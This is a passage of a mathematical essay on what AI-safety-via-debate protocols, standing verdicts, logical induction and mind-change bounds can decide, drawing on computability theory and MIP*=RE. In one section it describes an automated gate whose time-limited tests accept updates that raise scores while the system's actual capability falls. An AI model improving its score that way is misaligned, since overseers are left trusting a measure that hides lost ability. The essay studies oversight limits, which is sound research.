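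Alice has a much harder task than Bob in the stage-naming game. When the true answer is no, Bob does not need to know the future. Once Alice has named s, he computes g(x,s), g(x,s+1) and so on until he gets a "no". The guess settles on no, so his search always ends.

Alice has to name a stage after which "no" never appears, and no program can find such a stage in general. This is true even if there are at most three alarms and everyone knows the total is odd. For any program p, we can build a monitor that raises an alarm at step 1 and then runs p. If p halts at step h, the monitor raises two more alarms, at steps h and h + 1. The total is either one or three, so Alice is always the honest debater.

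Suppose some program could compute a winning s for her from the text of any such monitor. If p halts at step h, the count at that step is two, so s has to be later than h, or Bob would name h and win. We could then find out whether p ever halts by running it for s steps, since if it hasn't halted by then it never will. This would decide the halting problem, so no such program exists.

Alice can be honest and know the right answer but still lose. If she underestimates the stage at which the answer settles, Bob can beat her with a simple search. If Bob goes first and the true answer is no, he has the hard job of not underestimating that stage.

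Winning longer games can require strategies that are even harder to compute. Michael Rabin had already found a game with computable rules in which no computable strategy wins. In Blass's game, anyone with a winning strategy for the answering player can use it to look up the true answer for every n, so the strategy must be at least as hard to compute as the question.

### Entangled provers

Complexity theorists have found another way for a verifier to go beyond decidable questions, without having to read a huge number. The verifier questions two provers who cannot communicate. Unlike debaters, both provers want the verifier to accept. They may share entangled quantum particles before the questioning starts. Measurements on these particles can give correlated results that no prior agreement could reproduce.

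In the simplest version, a nonlocal game, the verifier picks two questions at random, sends one to each prover, and uses a fixed rule to accept or reject their answers. The value of the game is the highest probability of acceptance the provers can reach or approach.

*MIP∗ = RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) shows how to efficiently convert any program M into a nonlocal game whose value is 1 if M halts and at most ½ if it doesn't. MIP∗ is the class of questions that a polynomial-time verifier can settle by questioning entangled provers, and RE is another name for Σ1. The verifier runs in time polynomial in the length of the input (*Halting Is Poly-Time Quantum Provable*, 2020), however long M takes to halt. MIP∗ contains nothing beyond Σ1, because a program can try finite strategies one after another until it finds one that wins often enough.

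Entanglement is essential here. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2021) explain in a shorter article, also called *MIP∗ = RE*, that without entanglement a prover's strategy is a table with one answer for each possible question. This table has at most exponential size, so the problems stay decidable. With entanglement, there is no limit in advance on the size of the quantum state the provers may need.

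The proof relies on a procedure called compression, which turns a sequence of games G₁, G₂, … into a new sequence G′₁, G′₂, … that the verifier can check in far fewer steps. If checking Gₙ takes a number of steps polynomial in n, checking G′ₙ takes roughly log n. The provers take over most of the verifier's job by measuring entangled particles to generate their own questions and by supplying a proof that the original rule would have accepted their answers. The verifier spot-checks that proof.

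A game with value 1 keeps that value after compression, and a game with value at most ½ stays at or below ½. But the provers may need more entanglement. To win G′ₙ with probability ½, they need a shared state whose dimension is at least 2ⁿ and at least the dimension they would need for Gₙ.

Mousavi, Nezhadi and Yuen (2021), in *Nonlocal Games, Compression Theorems, and the Arithmetical Hierarchy*, outline how this leads to a game for the halting problem. In Gₙ, the verifier runs M for n steps and accepts if it halts. If it doesn't, the verifier plays G′ₙ₊₁, the compressed version of the next game. (The definition is circular, but Kleene's recursion theorem allows it.)

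- Suppose M halts after T steps. Then G_T has value 1, so its compressed version has value 1, so the game before it does too, and so on back to G₁. The verifier in G₁ has run only one step of M.
- Suppose M never halts. Then winning G₁ with probability ½ takes at least as much entanglement as winning G₂, which takes at least as much as G₃, and so on. The required dimension is larger than 2ⁿ for every n, so no finite strategy is enough.

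The provers still have to deal with the distant future, because the entangled state they need grows with the running time of M. They can convince the verifier that M halts, but not that it runs forever. If they fail to convince it, M may still halt, because they may just have played the game badly.

### Removing the gap

The gap between 1 and ½ lets the verifier tell the two cases apart. In *On the complexity of zero gap MIP*, Mousavi, Nezhadi and Yuen (2020) removed this gap and asked whether the value is exactly 1 or less than 1. They proved that, with three provers, a verifier can encode exactly the Π2 questions this way. In a 2021 paper, they proved the same for two provers.

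The problem is in Π2 because the value is 1 exactly when, for every m, some finite strategy wins with probability at least 1 − 1/m. We can read this as a two-move game in which Bob names m and Alice describes a strategy. Conversely, any statement of the form "for all m there is an n" can be encoded as a game. The verifier plays a halting game for the first m, in which the program searches for a suitable n, and then a compressed game that covers all later values of m. The value of the resulting game is 1 exactly when the search succeeds for every m.

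Other versions of the problem fall at other levels. Lin (2025), in *MIPco = coRE*, studied the commuting-operator model, a more general description of entanglement in which the provers' measurements need only give the same results in either order. In this model, the class with a gap is exactly Π1. Douglas and Mghirbi (2026), in *A trace costs one quantifier*, asked whether the provers can win with certainty, rather than whether they can get arbitrarily close to it.

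| Entanglement | Question about the game | Level |
|---|---|---|
| finite-dimensional | Is the value 1, or at most ½? | Σ1 |
| finite-dimensional | Is the value exactly 1? | Π2 |
| finite-dimensional | Can the provers win with certainty? | Σ1 |
| infinite-dimensional, with a separate system for each prover | Can the provers win with certainty? | Σ2 |
| commuting-operator | Can the provers win with certainty? | Π1 |

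Like the stage-naming game, the Σ2 result has the form "there is a number κ such that, for every d, a finite test succeeds." A program with a halting oracle can find a suitable κ, if there is one, by trying 1, 2, 3, … in turn. If the provers can't win with certainty, this search never ends. Douglas and Mghirbi proved that, even with a halting oracle, no program that finishes on every game can compute in advance a number by which the search must succeed if it ever will.

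The size of the gap determines how many plays the verifier needs to reach a verdict. With values of 1 and ½, twenty plays are enough, because if M never halts, the provers win all twenty with probability less than one in a million. *XOR Games at Full Tilt* (Cleve, Culf and Taller, 2026) gives a protocol for the halting problem in which each prover answers with a single bit, but the two acceptance probabilities, both close to ¾, differ by only about 10⁻⁸. Telling them apart would take roughly 10¹⁶ plays, which is hopeless in practice, though the verifier does know the number in advance.

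Without a fixed gap, no fixed number of plays is enough to decide the statement. In the three-prover construction, each compression moves the value at least halfway to 1. If a false statement first fails after 40 compressions, dishonest provers can keep their chance of rejection to about 2⁻⁴⁰ per play, and will probably get through a million plays without a rejection. A rejection doesn't show that the statement is false either, because even when it is true, the honest provers may be able to approach certainty of passing without reaching it.

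No program can compute, for every input, a positive lower bound on how far the value falls short of 1 when the answer is no. The verifier could use such a bound to work out how many plays to run. But another program could use it to confirm every "yes" by searching for a strategy that comes closer to 1 than the bound allows. All these questions would then be in Σ1, and some Π2 questions are not.

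## What changes when the debaters are computer programs

To win the stage-naming game, Alice may need a number that no program can find. But AI debaters are programs, so suppose each side's honest strategy must be a program that computes the next message from the input and the messages so far. A trained neural network counts as a program, however long its training took. Lu (2026) points out in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* that any fixed finite string, such as a file of trained weights, could be copied into the text of an ordinary program, so it can't make an undecidable question decidable.

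### Running the honest strategies against each other

Suppose also that the judge is a program and that every debate ends in a final verdict. Then the question was already decidable. Let A be the honest strategy for yes and B the honest strategy for no. Given an input, we run A against B and read off the verdict. We always get one because every debate ends, and it is correct because the honest strategy for the true answer wins against every opponent.

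Unlike the earlier argument about trees of debates, this one allows messages of any length, so naming huge numbers no longer helps. It also assumes very little about honest strategies, since A and B only have to beat each other. We would therefore gain nothing by requiring honest strategies to defeat only opponents that are programs.

If the judge consults an oracle for human opinions, we can run A against B with the same oracle, so the question is decidable relative to those opinions. In the doubly-efficient debates of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, where honest debaters work within a time limit, the run is also fast, taking about as long as the debaters and judge combined. These debates save the judge time, but running the three programs together is enough to compute the answer.

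Tossing coins doesn't change this, just as it didn't for the trees of debates. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies automated gates that approve or reject an AI system's proposed changes to itself. Suppose a gate tosses coins, always halts, and is right with probability at least 2/3 on every input. A program can follow every possible sequence of tosses, compute the exact probability of approval, and approve if it is at least ½. The same calculation works for a debate between A and B in which all parties toss coins. Moser and colleagues add that a gate which consults a human falls outside their theorems. The self-play argument covers a judge who consults a human, but only relative to the human's answers, and it doesn't settle whether those answers are computable.

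Even when a question is decidable, a particular debate about it may have no computable honest strategy. *Undecidable problems* (2012) shows how in a short proof of Rabin's theorem. The proof uses a set S of numbers that a program can list. Infinitely many numbers lie outside S, but no program can list infinitely many of them. Alice names x₁, Bob names x₂, and Alice names x₃. She wins if x₁ + x₂ is the number at position x₃ in the list of S. Bob can always win by choosing x₂ so that the sum falls outside S, so it is trivial to decide who can win. But no program can choose such an x₂ for every x₁, because its sums would form an infinite, listable collection of numbers outside S.

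Restricting both players to programs can change the result of a game. *Transfinite game values in infinite games* (2021) describes a position in draughts on an infinite board that is a draw under perfect play but a win for White if both players are programs. Black can survive only by following an endless path through a certain tree. Such paths exist, but no program can follow one, so a program playing Black eventually makes a mistake and loses. Someone who had only watched programs play would wrongly conclude that White wins under perfect play.

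### A debater who never replies

The self-play argument fails if the debate never ends. Suppose a program raises at most one alarm, and the question is whether it raises any. Alice defends yes and Bob defends no. Alice runs the program and, if she sees an alarm, names the step at which it occurred. Her strategy is computable, and it wins whenever there is an alarm. If the program never raises one, she searches forever, Bob has nothing to refute, and the judge never rules.

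The judge can't always tell whether a silent debater is slow or will never reply. For any program p, we can build a debater that runs p and replies as soon as p halts. A judge program that could always predict whether a reply was coming would therefore solve the halting problem. Designers of computer networks have a similar difficulty telling a crashed machine from a slow one.

The judge could set a deadline for each reply and rule that a debater who misses it loses. In a game with a fixed number of moves, every debate would then end. If the judge can compute the deadline, the self-play argument applies again, so for an undecidable question at least one honest program must lose on some input.

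Alternatively, the judge can rule provisionally against whoever owes a reply. In the alarm example, the judge rules "no alarm" until Alice names a step. The ruling is eventually correct for every program, but the judge may have to reverse it once.

### No general test for convergence

The judge has no general way to compute when a provisional ruling has settled and can be declared final. Lu's May 2026 paper is mainly about when a self-improving agent can safely stop consulting the teacher it learns from, but an appendix proves that no program can return, for every convergent guess function and input, a stage after which the guess never changes. This remains true even if the guess changes at most once on each input.

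The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. It uses the halting policy, which answers "no" until a program halts and so changes its guess at most once. If a certifier could always return a stage after which this guess never changes, the guess at that stage would be correct, and we could solve the halting problem by reading it. So there is no such certifier.

A weaker procedure that returned some stage at which the guess was right, with no guarantee about later stages, would fail for the same reason. We could compute the guess at that stage and again solve the halting problem.

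The mathematics is classical, as Lu acknowledges, and close to the earlier point that a known waiting time makes a question decidable. Lu applies it to agents that rewrite their own stopping rules. The result covers both a rule such as "stop after several unchanged scores" and an agent that keeps revising the rule, because both are programs. A rule could still be reliable for a restricted family of guess functions.

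The result matters for proposals that depend on an exchange running until opinions settle. In *AI safety via market making*, one model predicts the judge's final opinion, and a second model earns rewards by shifting that prediction with new arguments. The training procedure stops after a set number of steps, but according to the proposal, if it always ran to convergence, no single further argument should change the prediction much. No general test can confirm that the procedure has converged. If arguments have a maximum length, a program could in principle try every possible next argument, but a longer series of arguments could still change the prediction.

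### Standing verdicts

Suppose the judge keeps a standing verdict, which holds until later evidence reverses it, instead of giving a final one. Let g be a guess function for the question, and let Alice defend yes and Bob defend no. The verdict starts as g(x,0). At any time, either debater may show a stage t, later than every stage shown so far, at which the guess favours their side. The judge computes g(x,t) to check this, and the verdict is always the guess at the latest stage shown. The debate has no end, and the debaters don't take turns, so a silent debater can't hold it up.

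The honest strategy is a simple search. Whenever the verdict is against the honest debater, they compute the guess at later and later stages until one favours them, then show it. It follows from the definitions that this makes the verdict converge to the truth against any opponent. Suppose the true answer is yes and the guess settles at stage s. Bob can show only stages before s, because the guess is yes from s onwards. Each stage he shows must be later than the last, so he eventually runs out. If the verdict is then against Alice, her search finds a "yes" by stage s at the latest, and Bob can never reverse it. The same proof works with the roles swapped.

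In the running example, the verdict on "is the total odd?" starts as no. Alice shows step 3, Bob shows step 40, and Alice shows step 1000. Bob then searches forever without success. If Alice had waited and shown step 1000 first, the verdict would have changed only once.

The number of reversals can never exceed the number of mind changes, however badly the debaters play. When the verdict reverses, the guess at the newly shown stage differs from the guess at the previously shown stage, so there is at least one mind change between them. The stretches between successive shown stages don't overlap, so each reversal corresponds to a different mind change.

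The judge also does less work than someone who computes the guess at every stage. Only the losing debater has a reason to show a stage, so the judge can ignore the other. The judge can also disqualify a debater whose stage fails the check, since an honest debater never shows such a stage. If at least one debater is honest, the judge computes g once at the start, once for each reversal, and at most once more for a failed claim.

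When the judge and the honest strategies are programs, standing verdicts can settle only limit-computable questions. Suppose a protocol's standing verdict converges to the truth whenever the debater defending the truth plays honestly. We run the two honest strategies against each other one step at a time, treating a debater who is still computing as silent. Let g(x,s) be the standing verdict after s steps. Then g is a guess function that settles on the true answer, because one of the two strategies defends that answer. These protocols therefore settle exactly the limit-computable questions, whereas debates between programs that always end in a final verdict settle only decidable ones. If the judge uses an oracle, both statements hold relative to that oracle.

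*Toggling operators in computability logic* (Japaridze, 2009) proves a closely related theorem about a machine playing against its environment. The environment names x, and the machine answers yes or no. The machine may change its answer any finite number of times and wins if its last answer is true. Some program wins for every x exactly when the question is limit-computable. If the machine had to announce which answer was its last, it could win only for decidable questions, since the environment could ignore all earlier answers.

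Japaridze's proof builds the guess function from two conditions, q and r, that a program can check. The answer is yes exactly when some i makes q(i,j) true for all j, and no exactly when some i makes r(i,j) true for all j. The machine starts with i = 1 and answers yes while it checks q(1,1), q(1,2) and so on. If a check fails, it switches to no and checks r(1,1), r(1,2) and so on. If one of those fails too, it returns to yes with i = 2. Eventually it reaches an i that passes every check for the correct answer, and it never switches again. Two debaters could divide this work, each proposing values of i for its own side and looking for failed checks on the other.

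Japaridze's question of whether string x has lower Kolmogorov complexity than string y makes a good debate. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The question is limit-computable but in neither Σ1 nor Π1. Alice defends yes by showing programs that print x, and Bob defends no by showing programs that print y. They also state how many steps each program takes so that the judge can run it, and the judge runs no other programs. The verdict is yes while Alice has the shorter program and no otherwise. An honest debater runs all short programs in parallel and eventually finds the shortest one for their string, which a dishonest opponent can't beat. *A survey of computability logic* (2016) describes a similar search for the complexity of a single string, which starts with an upper bound and lowers it whenever a shorter program turns up. The search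 eventually reaches the right number but never rules out a still shorter program.

### Beliefs driven by bets

In standing-verdict debates, revisions come from an opponent who benefits from correcting the verdict. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses bets in a similar way. Its algorithm assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises the probabilities each day while a slower process lists theorems. Each probability serves as a price, so a share in a sentence with probability 0.7 costs 70 cents and is worth $1 if the sentence is true.

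A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares that a program can compute in polynomial time. It exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can set prices that no trader exploits. The program combines all possible traders into one, giving each a limited budget and a small weight. Each day it finds prices at which the combined trader can make at most a tiny profit.

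These prices converge. If the price of some sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy one share below 40 and sell it above 60, earning at least 20 cents per cycle. The trader never holds more than one share, so its profit would grow without limit while its risk stayed bounded, and the algorithm rules out that combination.

Prices converge to 1 for sentences that the axioms prove, to 0 for those they refute, and to something in between for those they leave open, so the limit is not always the truth. If a program runs forever but the axioms can't prove that it does, the price of "this program halts" converges to a positive number, while the simple policy of answering "no" until the program halts is right from the start. The advantage of logical induction is that it learns patterns early. If a fast procedure generates an endless series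 of programs that all halt, the price on day n of "the nth program halts" approaches 1, however long those programs run. If instead the programs all run forever, the price on day n of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0 for every computable f.

In general, no program can compute how long convergence takes. Suppose a computable function f(φ,ε) gave a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε, for every provable sentence φ. We could then search for a proof of φ while also searching for an ε and a day after f(φ,ε) on which the price is 1 − ε or lower. If φ is provable, we find the proof, and no such day exists. If φ is not provable, its price converges to a number below 1, so we eventually find such a day. The search would therefore decide which sentences are provable, which no program can do for a consistent theory that can describe computations. Garrabrant and colleagues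 call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### Acting on a verdict that may change

Someone who has to act at step 500 of the alarm example has a standing verdict of "even", which means that Alice, who is losing, has not yet shown a later stage with an odd count. If she has searched only as far as step 500, the verdict is no more informative than the log.

Waiting longer doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. If the question is undecidable, any computable rule for when to stop waiting and act on the verdict goes wrong on infinitely many inputs. If it went wrong on only finitely many, we could add a list of those inputs and their correct answers to the program, and it would decide the question.

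A standing verdict is more useful when the action based on it can be reversed. Putnam observed that someone who always believes the latest answer makes only finitely many mistakes. If each switch does a fixed amount of harm, the total harm from switching is at most that amount times the number of mind changes. If the harm grows for as long as the verdict is wrong, the total is still finite, but for an undecidable question no program can compute an upper bound on it for every input. This is because if a program could compute a number b such that the verdict is wrong at no more than b steps, most of the first 2b + 1 verdicts would be right, and a majority vote among them would decide the question. When a single mistake is irreversible and catastrophic, a standing verdict offers no protection without a further assumption about when the verdict settles.

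Lu's experiments illustrate the danger of treating stability as evidence, although they concern finite learning problems. A learner queried a perfectly reliable teacher about an unknown rule, and the experiments compared criteria for when it could stop relying on the teacher. The target was an error rate of at most 2%. When 90% of inputs came from a narrow, frequent group and 10% from the full range, stopping once predictions looked stable left the error rate above the target in 193 of 600 trials. Checking predictions against fresh answers from the teacher was safer. Even when only 1% of inputs came from the full range, this check let the learner stop in about 91% of trials, with an average error of 0.3% and no observed breach of the target. But the check needs a supply of correct answers, and no program can provide them on demand for an undecidable question.

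Sometimes the person acting needs to know only what will happen within a fixed period. A debate about whether the number of alarms in the next million steps is odd, for example, can end in a final verdict, because the question is decidable. Moser and colleagues show how repeatedly replacing a question about the limit with one about a fixed period can go wrong. They imagine a gate that tests an AI system on a set of tasks, with a time limit, and accepts any update that raises the score. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the original system solves all of them but too slowly to score any points. Each update makes the system fast enough on one task to score a point, but unable to solve another that it used to solve slowly. After five updates the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the system can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. A test with a longer time limit would reveal the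 loss, so they recommend running one from time to time.

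## Limiting the number of mind changes

A judge may also be able to reach a final verdict on a question about an endless run if the number of times the guess can change has a known limit. This mind-change bound may be a fixed number, a number computed from the input, or a looser limit described with infinite ordinals.

### The Ershov hierarchy

Suppose the guess always starts at "no". A set is n-c.e. if some guess function for membership in it changes at most n times on every input. (The letters stand for "computably enumerable", which describes a set whose members a program can list.) A yes-or-no question is at level n if the inputs with the answer yes form an n-c.e. set. These are the finite levels of the Ershov hierarchy, named after the logician Yuri Ershov. Alarm programs provide an example at every level:

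- **One change:** does the program ever raise an alarm? The guess switches to "yes" at the first alarm.
- **Two changes:** does it raise exactly one alarm? The guess switches to "yes" at the first alarm and back to "no" at the second.
- **k changes:** is the number of alarms odd, given that there are at most k? The guess switches at every alarm.

Level 1 is Σ1. If the guess starts at "yes" instead, one change gives Π1, as in the parallel that Terwijn draws with learning.

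A program raises exactly one alarm if it raises at least one but not at least two, so the set of such programs is one listable set minus another. *Asymptotic Density and the Ershov Hierarchy* (Downey, Jockusch and colleagues, 2013) states the general version of this well-known fact. Every n-c.e. set can be written as (A₁ − A₂) ∪ (A₃ − A₄) ∪ …, where A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Aₙ are listable sets and Aₙ stands alone at the end if n is odd. For alarms, Aᵢ is the set of programs that raise at least i alarms. Classifying sets by how many subtractions they take gives the difference hierarchy, whose finite levels are the same as those of the Ershov hierarchy.

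No question at level k is harder than deciding whether a monitor that raises at most k alarms raises an odd number of them. For any guess function that starts at "no" and changes at most k times, a monitor can run the function and raise an alarm at each change. The final guess is "yes" exactly when the number of alarms is odd.

Each extra mind change lets us settle new questions. *What Can Postselection on Halting Decide?* (Farhat and Didehvar, 2026) proves this directly, and we can adapt the proof to alarms. Suppose a guess function g settled the parity of every monitor with at most n + 1 alarms and never changed more than n times. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a monitor x that computes g(x,0), g(x,1), … in turn and raises an alarm whenever the guess matches the parity of its own alarms so far. It stops for good after n + 1 alarms.

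The first alarm may come before the guess changes. After each alarm the guess is wrong, so x raises another only if the guess changes. With at most n changes there are at most n + 1 alarms, so x never needs more alarms than its limit allows. The final guess therefore disagrees with the true parity, which contradicts the assumption about g. The proof works whether g starts at "yes" or "no".

### What the bound gives a judge

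If the guess can change at most k times, the verdict is final once the judge has seen k changes. Until then, it is provisional. For example, if each alarm changes the guess and there can be at most three alarms, the verdict is final after the third.

A guess that makes all k of its allowed changes always ends at the same answer. If it starts at "no", that answer is "yes" when k is odd and "no" when k is even. With at most three alarms, the debater defending "odd" can therefore win outright by showing all three, while the debater defending "even" can only hold a verdict that may be right but remains open to reversal. A judge who studies the program's code may sometimes do better, for example by noticing that the program has no way to raise another alarm. But no computable method can always reach a correct final verdict, since the question is undecidable even with a maximum of one alarm.

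The bound also lets the judge of a standing-verdict debate plan for at most k reversals. If at least one debater is honest and a failed check means disqualification, the judge needs to evaluate the guess at most k + 2 times. The bound does not limit how long a wrong verdict may stand.

The log can also disprove a bound on mind changes, but not a claim of convergence alone. For example, a fourth alarm would disprove the claim that there are at most three.

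### The counting method

Knowing the exact number of changes is much more useful than knowing the maximum. If we know the guess changes exactly three times, we can wait for the third change and then answer. If the maximum is 1000, the exact number takes only 10 bits to write down.

For a single yes-or-no question, we don't need to wait, because the starting guess and the parity of the count give the answer. But this takes ten bits of advice to get a one-bit answer. The method is more useful when one count answers many questions. In *Gems in the Field of Bounded Queries*, Gasarch asks which of 1000 programs halt. A halting oracle can answer "do at least 500 of these programs halt?", because we can build a program that runs all 1000 and halts once 500 of them have halted. Ten such questions, each chosen after seeing the previous answer, are enough to find the exact number. If it is 783, we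 run all the programs until 783 have halted, and then we know the other 217 never will. Beigel, Hay and Owings discovered this method independently in the early 1980s.

Nine questions would not be enough for any group of 512 or more programs, even with a different oracle. Nine yes-or-no answers allow at most 512 outcomes, so they would narrow the possible membership patterns to at most 512 candidates. By Beigel's theorem, no algorithm can narrow the patterns of m items to m candidates when the set is undecidable.

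We can't narrow down the count either. Among n programs, the number that halt is between 0 and n, which leaves n + 1 possibilities. Kummer's theorem, which *Low, Superlow, and Superduperlow Sets* (2015) states and uses, rules out any general method for eliminating even one of them. If a program could always list at most n candidates that included the true count, the set of halting programs would be decidable, which it isn't.

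Finding even the parity of the number of halting programs among 1000 programs takes ten questions if we may ask only halting questions. With an oracle that answered parity questions directly, we would need one. Gasarch reports more generally that, for an undecidable listable set A, n questions to any listable set cannot determine the parity of the number of items in A among 2ⁿ given items. A true "yes" to a halting question, however, comes with evidence we can check by running programs.

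The number of halting questions we need also depends on whether we may choose each one after seeing the earlier answers. Farhat and Didehvar give a short proof that, if the starting guess may be either answer, a question can be settled in the limit with at most n changes of guess exactly when it can be answered using n halting questions fixed in advance. To get the answer from halting questions, we ask whether the guess changes at least once, at least twice, and so on up to n times, and flip the starting guess once for every "yes". For the converse, we start by assuming that all n halting questions have the answer "no" and correct each answer if the corresponding program halts. Each answer changes at most once, so the result changes at most n times.

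If we may choose each question after seeing the earlier answers, we can find the count by binary search. Beigel, Gasarch and Hay showed that the resulting hierarchy fits together with the difference hierarchy in a logarithmic way:

| Mind changes allowed | Halting questions, fixed in advance | Halting questions, chosen one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 1023 | 1023 | 10 |

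### Disputes about the count

The counting method relies on correct advice. If someone tells us that 784 of the programs halt when only 783 do, we wait forever for the last one. If they tell us 782, we stop too early and wrongly conclude that one program runs forever, though we may discover the mistake later. Gasarch shows that we can't save questions without risking waiting forever, because any method that finds out which of n programs halt, and finishes even when some answers are false, needs n questions.

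Suppose Alice says the alarm program raises exactly three alarms, and Bob says it raises exactly two. Alice can refute Bob by pointing to the alarms at steps 3, 40 and 1000. If the judge already knows that one of them is right, this shows that Alice is. Otherwise it shows only that Bob is wrong, since the program could still raise a fourth alarm.

Suppose Alice says there will be four alarms and Bob correctly says three. Bob can never show that the fourth alarm won't come, so he can't refute Alice's overcount unless it exceeds a known maximum. An undercount, however, can be refuted by showing another alarm. The judge can therefore put the burden of proof on whoever claims more, ruling for the lower count until someone shows the missing alarm. If one of the two counts is correct, the verdict converges to it, and Alice gains nothing by exaggerating.

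The rule helps only if one of the debaters has the right number. Kummer's theorem implies that we can't guarantee this when the debaters are programs. Suppose two such debaters each name a count whenever we ask how many of two given programs halt. If at least one debater were always right, together they would narrow the three possible counts to two, which would make the halting problem decidable. So both debaters are wrong about some pair of programs. Similarly, for any thousand such debaters, there is a list of a thousand programs for which they all name the wrong count. With 1001 debaters, we can guarantee that one is right by having each name a different number from 0 to 1000, but this is worthless because it rules out none of the possible counts.

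### A bound that comes from confidence

A mind-change bound does not have to come from a promise about the number of changes. Farhat and Didehvar study programs that toss coins and may answer on some runs but continue forever on others. They ignore the runs that never finish and take the more likely answer among the rest. Suppose the program halts with probability at least ρ on every input, and at least a fraction a of this halting probability belongs to the correct answer, where a > ½. They proved that such programs settle exactly the questions that take at most n halting questions fixed in advance, where n is the largest whole number with

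ρ · (a/(1 − a))ⁿ ≤ 1.

The number of mind changes is limited because probability assigned to an answer can't be taken back. Let ρ = 1/4 and a = 2/3, and suppose "no" leads at first with probability 1/6 against 1/12 for "yes". For "yes" to reach a two-thirds share of the total, its probability must rise to 1/3, which brings the total to 1/2. A second reversal raises "no" to 2/3 and the total to 1, leaving no probability for a third reversal.

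By the same formula, a program that halts at least half the time and is right in 90% of the runs that halt can settle only decidable questions. If the correct answer only has to be more likely than the wrong one, by any margin, these programs can settle every limit-computable question, even if they must halt with probability at least 99%. The margin between the two answers can then shrink with each reversal, so the total probability doesn't limit the number of reversals.

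### Counting down from infinity

The bound may depend on the input. In the earlier debate about whether string x has lower Kolmogorov complexity than string y, the verdict changes only when someone finds a shorter program for one of the strings. A program that contains the whole string is only slightly longer than the string, so if the debaters start from such programs for x and y, the number of changes is at most the combined length of x and y plus a constant. The judge can calculate this bound before the debate starts.

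Ordinals let us describe looser bounds. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the whole numbers. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω·2, ω·3 and so on. The ordinal ω² comes after every ordinal of the form ω·a + b, where a and b are whole numbers. No list of ordinals can keep decreasing forever, however large its first entry is.

We attach a counter to the guess function. The counter never goes up, and it must go down whenever the guess changes. A question is at level α if its counter always stays below α. Arai (2010) uses this definition in *Provably Δ₂⁰ and weakly descending chains*. At level ω, the counter starts at a whole number that a program computes from the input, so this level covers exactly the questions with a computable bound on mind changes. If the counter starts at ω, the program doesn't have to choose a whole number until the guess first changes.

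For example, suppose a monitor runs some program p and raises no alarms until p halts. If p outputs m, the monitor may then raise up to m alarms. The counter starts at ω and drops to m when p halts. No computable function h bounds the number of alarms for every such monitor. If one did, we could repeat the argument that separates the finite levels, using a monitor whose p computes h for that same monitor and outputs one more than the result.

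Anderson and Csima (2018), in *A bounded jump for the bounded Turing degrees*, found a similar counter in the natural question of whether a program halts if it may consult the halting oracle only up to a position that another program outputs. We guess "no" until the other program outputs that position. After that, only finitely many oracle answers matter, so we can bound the remaining changes. Anderson and Csima call an oracle for these questions a bounded jump. Repeating the construction n times, for n ≥ 2, gives an oracle that matches level ωⁿ exactly, as long as the programs using it compute in advance how far they will read.

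A counter that starts at ω² allows repeated estimates. We can read ω·a + b as a commitment to at most b further alarms before the next estimate, with at most a new estimates still to come. In the running example, the countdown might go like this:

| Step | Event | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | ω² |
| 3 | first alarm; two new estimates allowed, one alarm before the next | ω·2 + 1 |
| 40 | second alarm | ω·2 |
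| 1000 | third alarm; new estimate of four more | ω + 4 |

From then on the program outputs nothing and the counter stays at ω + 4, so the judge never gets a final verdict. The judge also could not have planned for a fixed number of reversals, because even at step 1000 the counter allows one more estimate of any size.

Freivalds and Smith (1992), in *On the Role of Procrastination for Machine Learning*, introduced ordinal bounds for programs that learn from examples. Ambainis, Jain and Sharma (1999), in *Ordinal mind change complexity of language identification*, describe such a bound as measuring how much a learner must keep revising its estimate of the number of mind changes it will make. The word "procrastination" fits because the learner puts off naming a number until it has seen more data.

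The judge can also check the commitment during the debate by comparing the counter's values before and after each change of guess. If the guess changes and the counter does not fall, the debater who supplied the counter has broken the commitment. Because every change must lower the counter, the guess can change only finitely many times, however high the counter starts.

### When the evidence is the only limit

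So far, the guesses have come from programs. Alexander (2014), in *Guessing, Mind-changing, and the Second Ambiguous Class*, considers an observer who reads an infinite sequence one term at a time and may use any rule for guessing, computable or not. The observer bases each guess on the finite part of the sequence read so far. Alexander measures how often the guess must change by looking at which finite parts still leave both answers possible.

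For logs with at most three alarms, the question is again whether the total is odd. After three alarms, the total must be odd. After two, it is even if no more alarms occur and odd if one does, so one more change of answer may be needed. After one alarm, two more changes may be needed, and at the start, three. Ordinals extend this ranking by remaining changes to questions with no finite maximum number of changes.

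He proved that, for every ordinal α > 0, an observer can guess correctly with a counter that starts no higher than α exactly when the question or its opposite is at level α of the difference hierarchy. Here the hierarchy is built from open sets instead of listable sets. Open sets are properties that a finite part of the sequence can confirm, such as "at least two alarms". Since the theorem allows any guessing rule, a more capable AI system reading the same log could not guess correctly with a smaller bound on its counter.

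### Agreeing on a notation

A program can't handle an ordinal directly, so it needs a notation, a way of writing the ordinals below a given one as strings that it can compare. Downey and colleagues point out that from ω² upward, which questions belong to a given level depends on the notation.

A standard construction shows how badly this can go wrong. It works for any limit-computable question and its guess function. For each input, it builds a part of the ordering with one endless row of points for each mind change, plus one extra row. The counter starts just past the end of the top row and drops to just past the end of the next row down whenever the guess changes. A program can add rows as it discovers changes, so it doesn't need to know in advance how many there will be. Each input uses finitely many rows, and putting the rows for all inputs end to end gives an ordering of length ω².

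This puts every limit-computable question at level ω² in some notation. The counter is computable and obeys all the rules, but it is built around the guess function, so it adds nothing to the promise that the guess will settle. Below ω², this construction fails in the usual systems of notation, where a program can tell whether a point has an immediate predecessor and find it if so. An ordering shorter than ω² has only finitely many points without an immediate predecessor. A program can store a list of these points, so it can translate between any two notations for the same ordinal.

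Debaters who use ordinal bounds therefore have to agree on a notation before they see the question. Otherwise a debater could choose a notation that makes the commitment empty. Mathematicians usually avoid this problem by using familiar notations, such as sums of powers of ω, although Arai declines to discuss what makes an ordering "standard".

### What a proof of convergence provides

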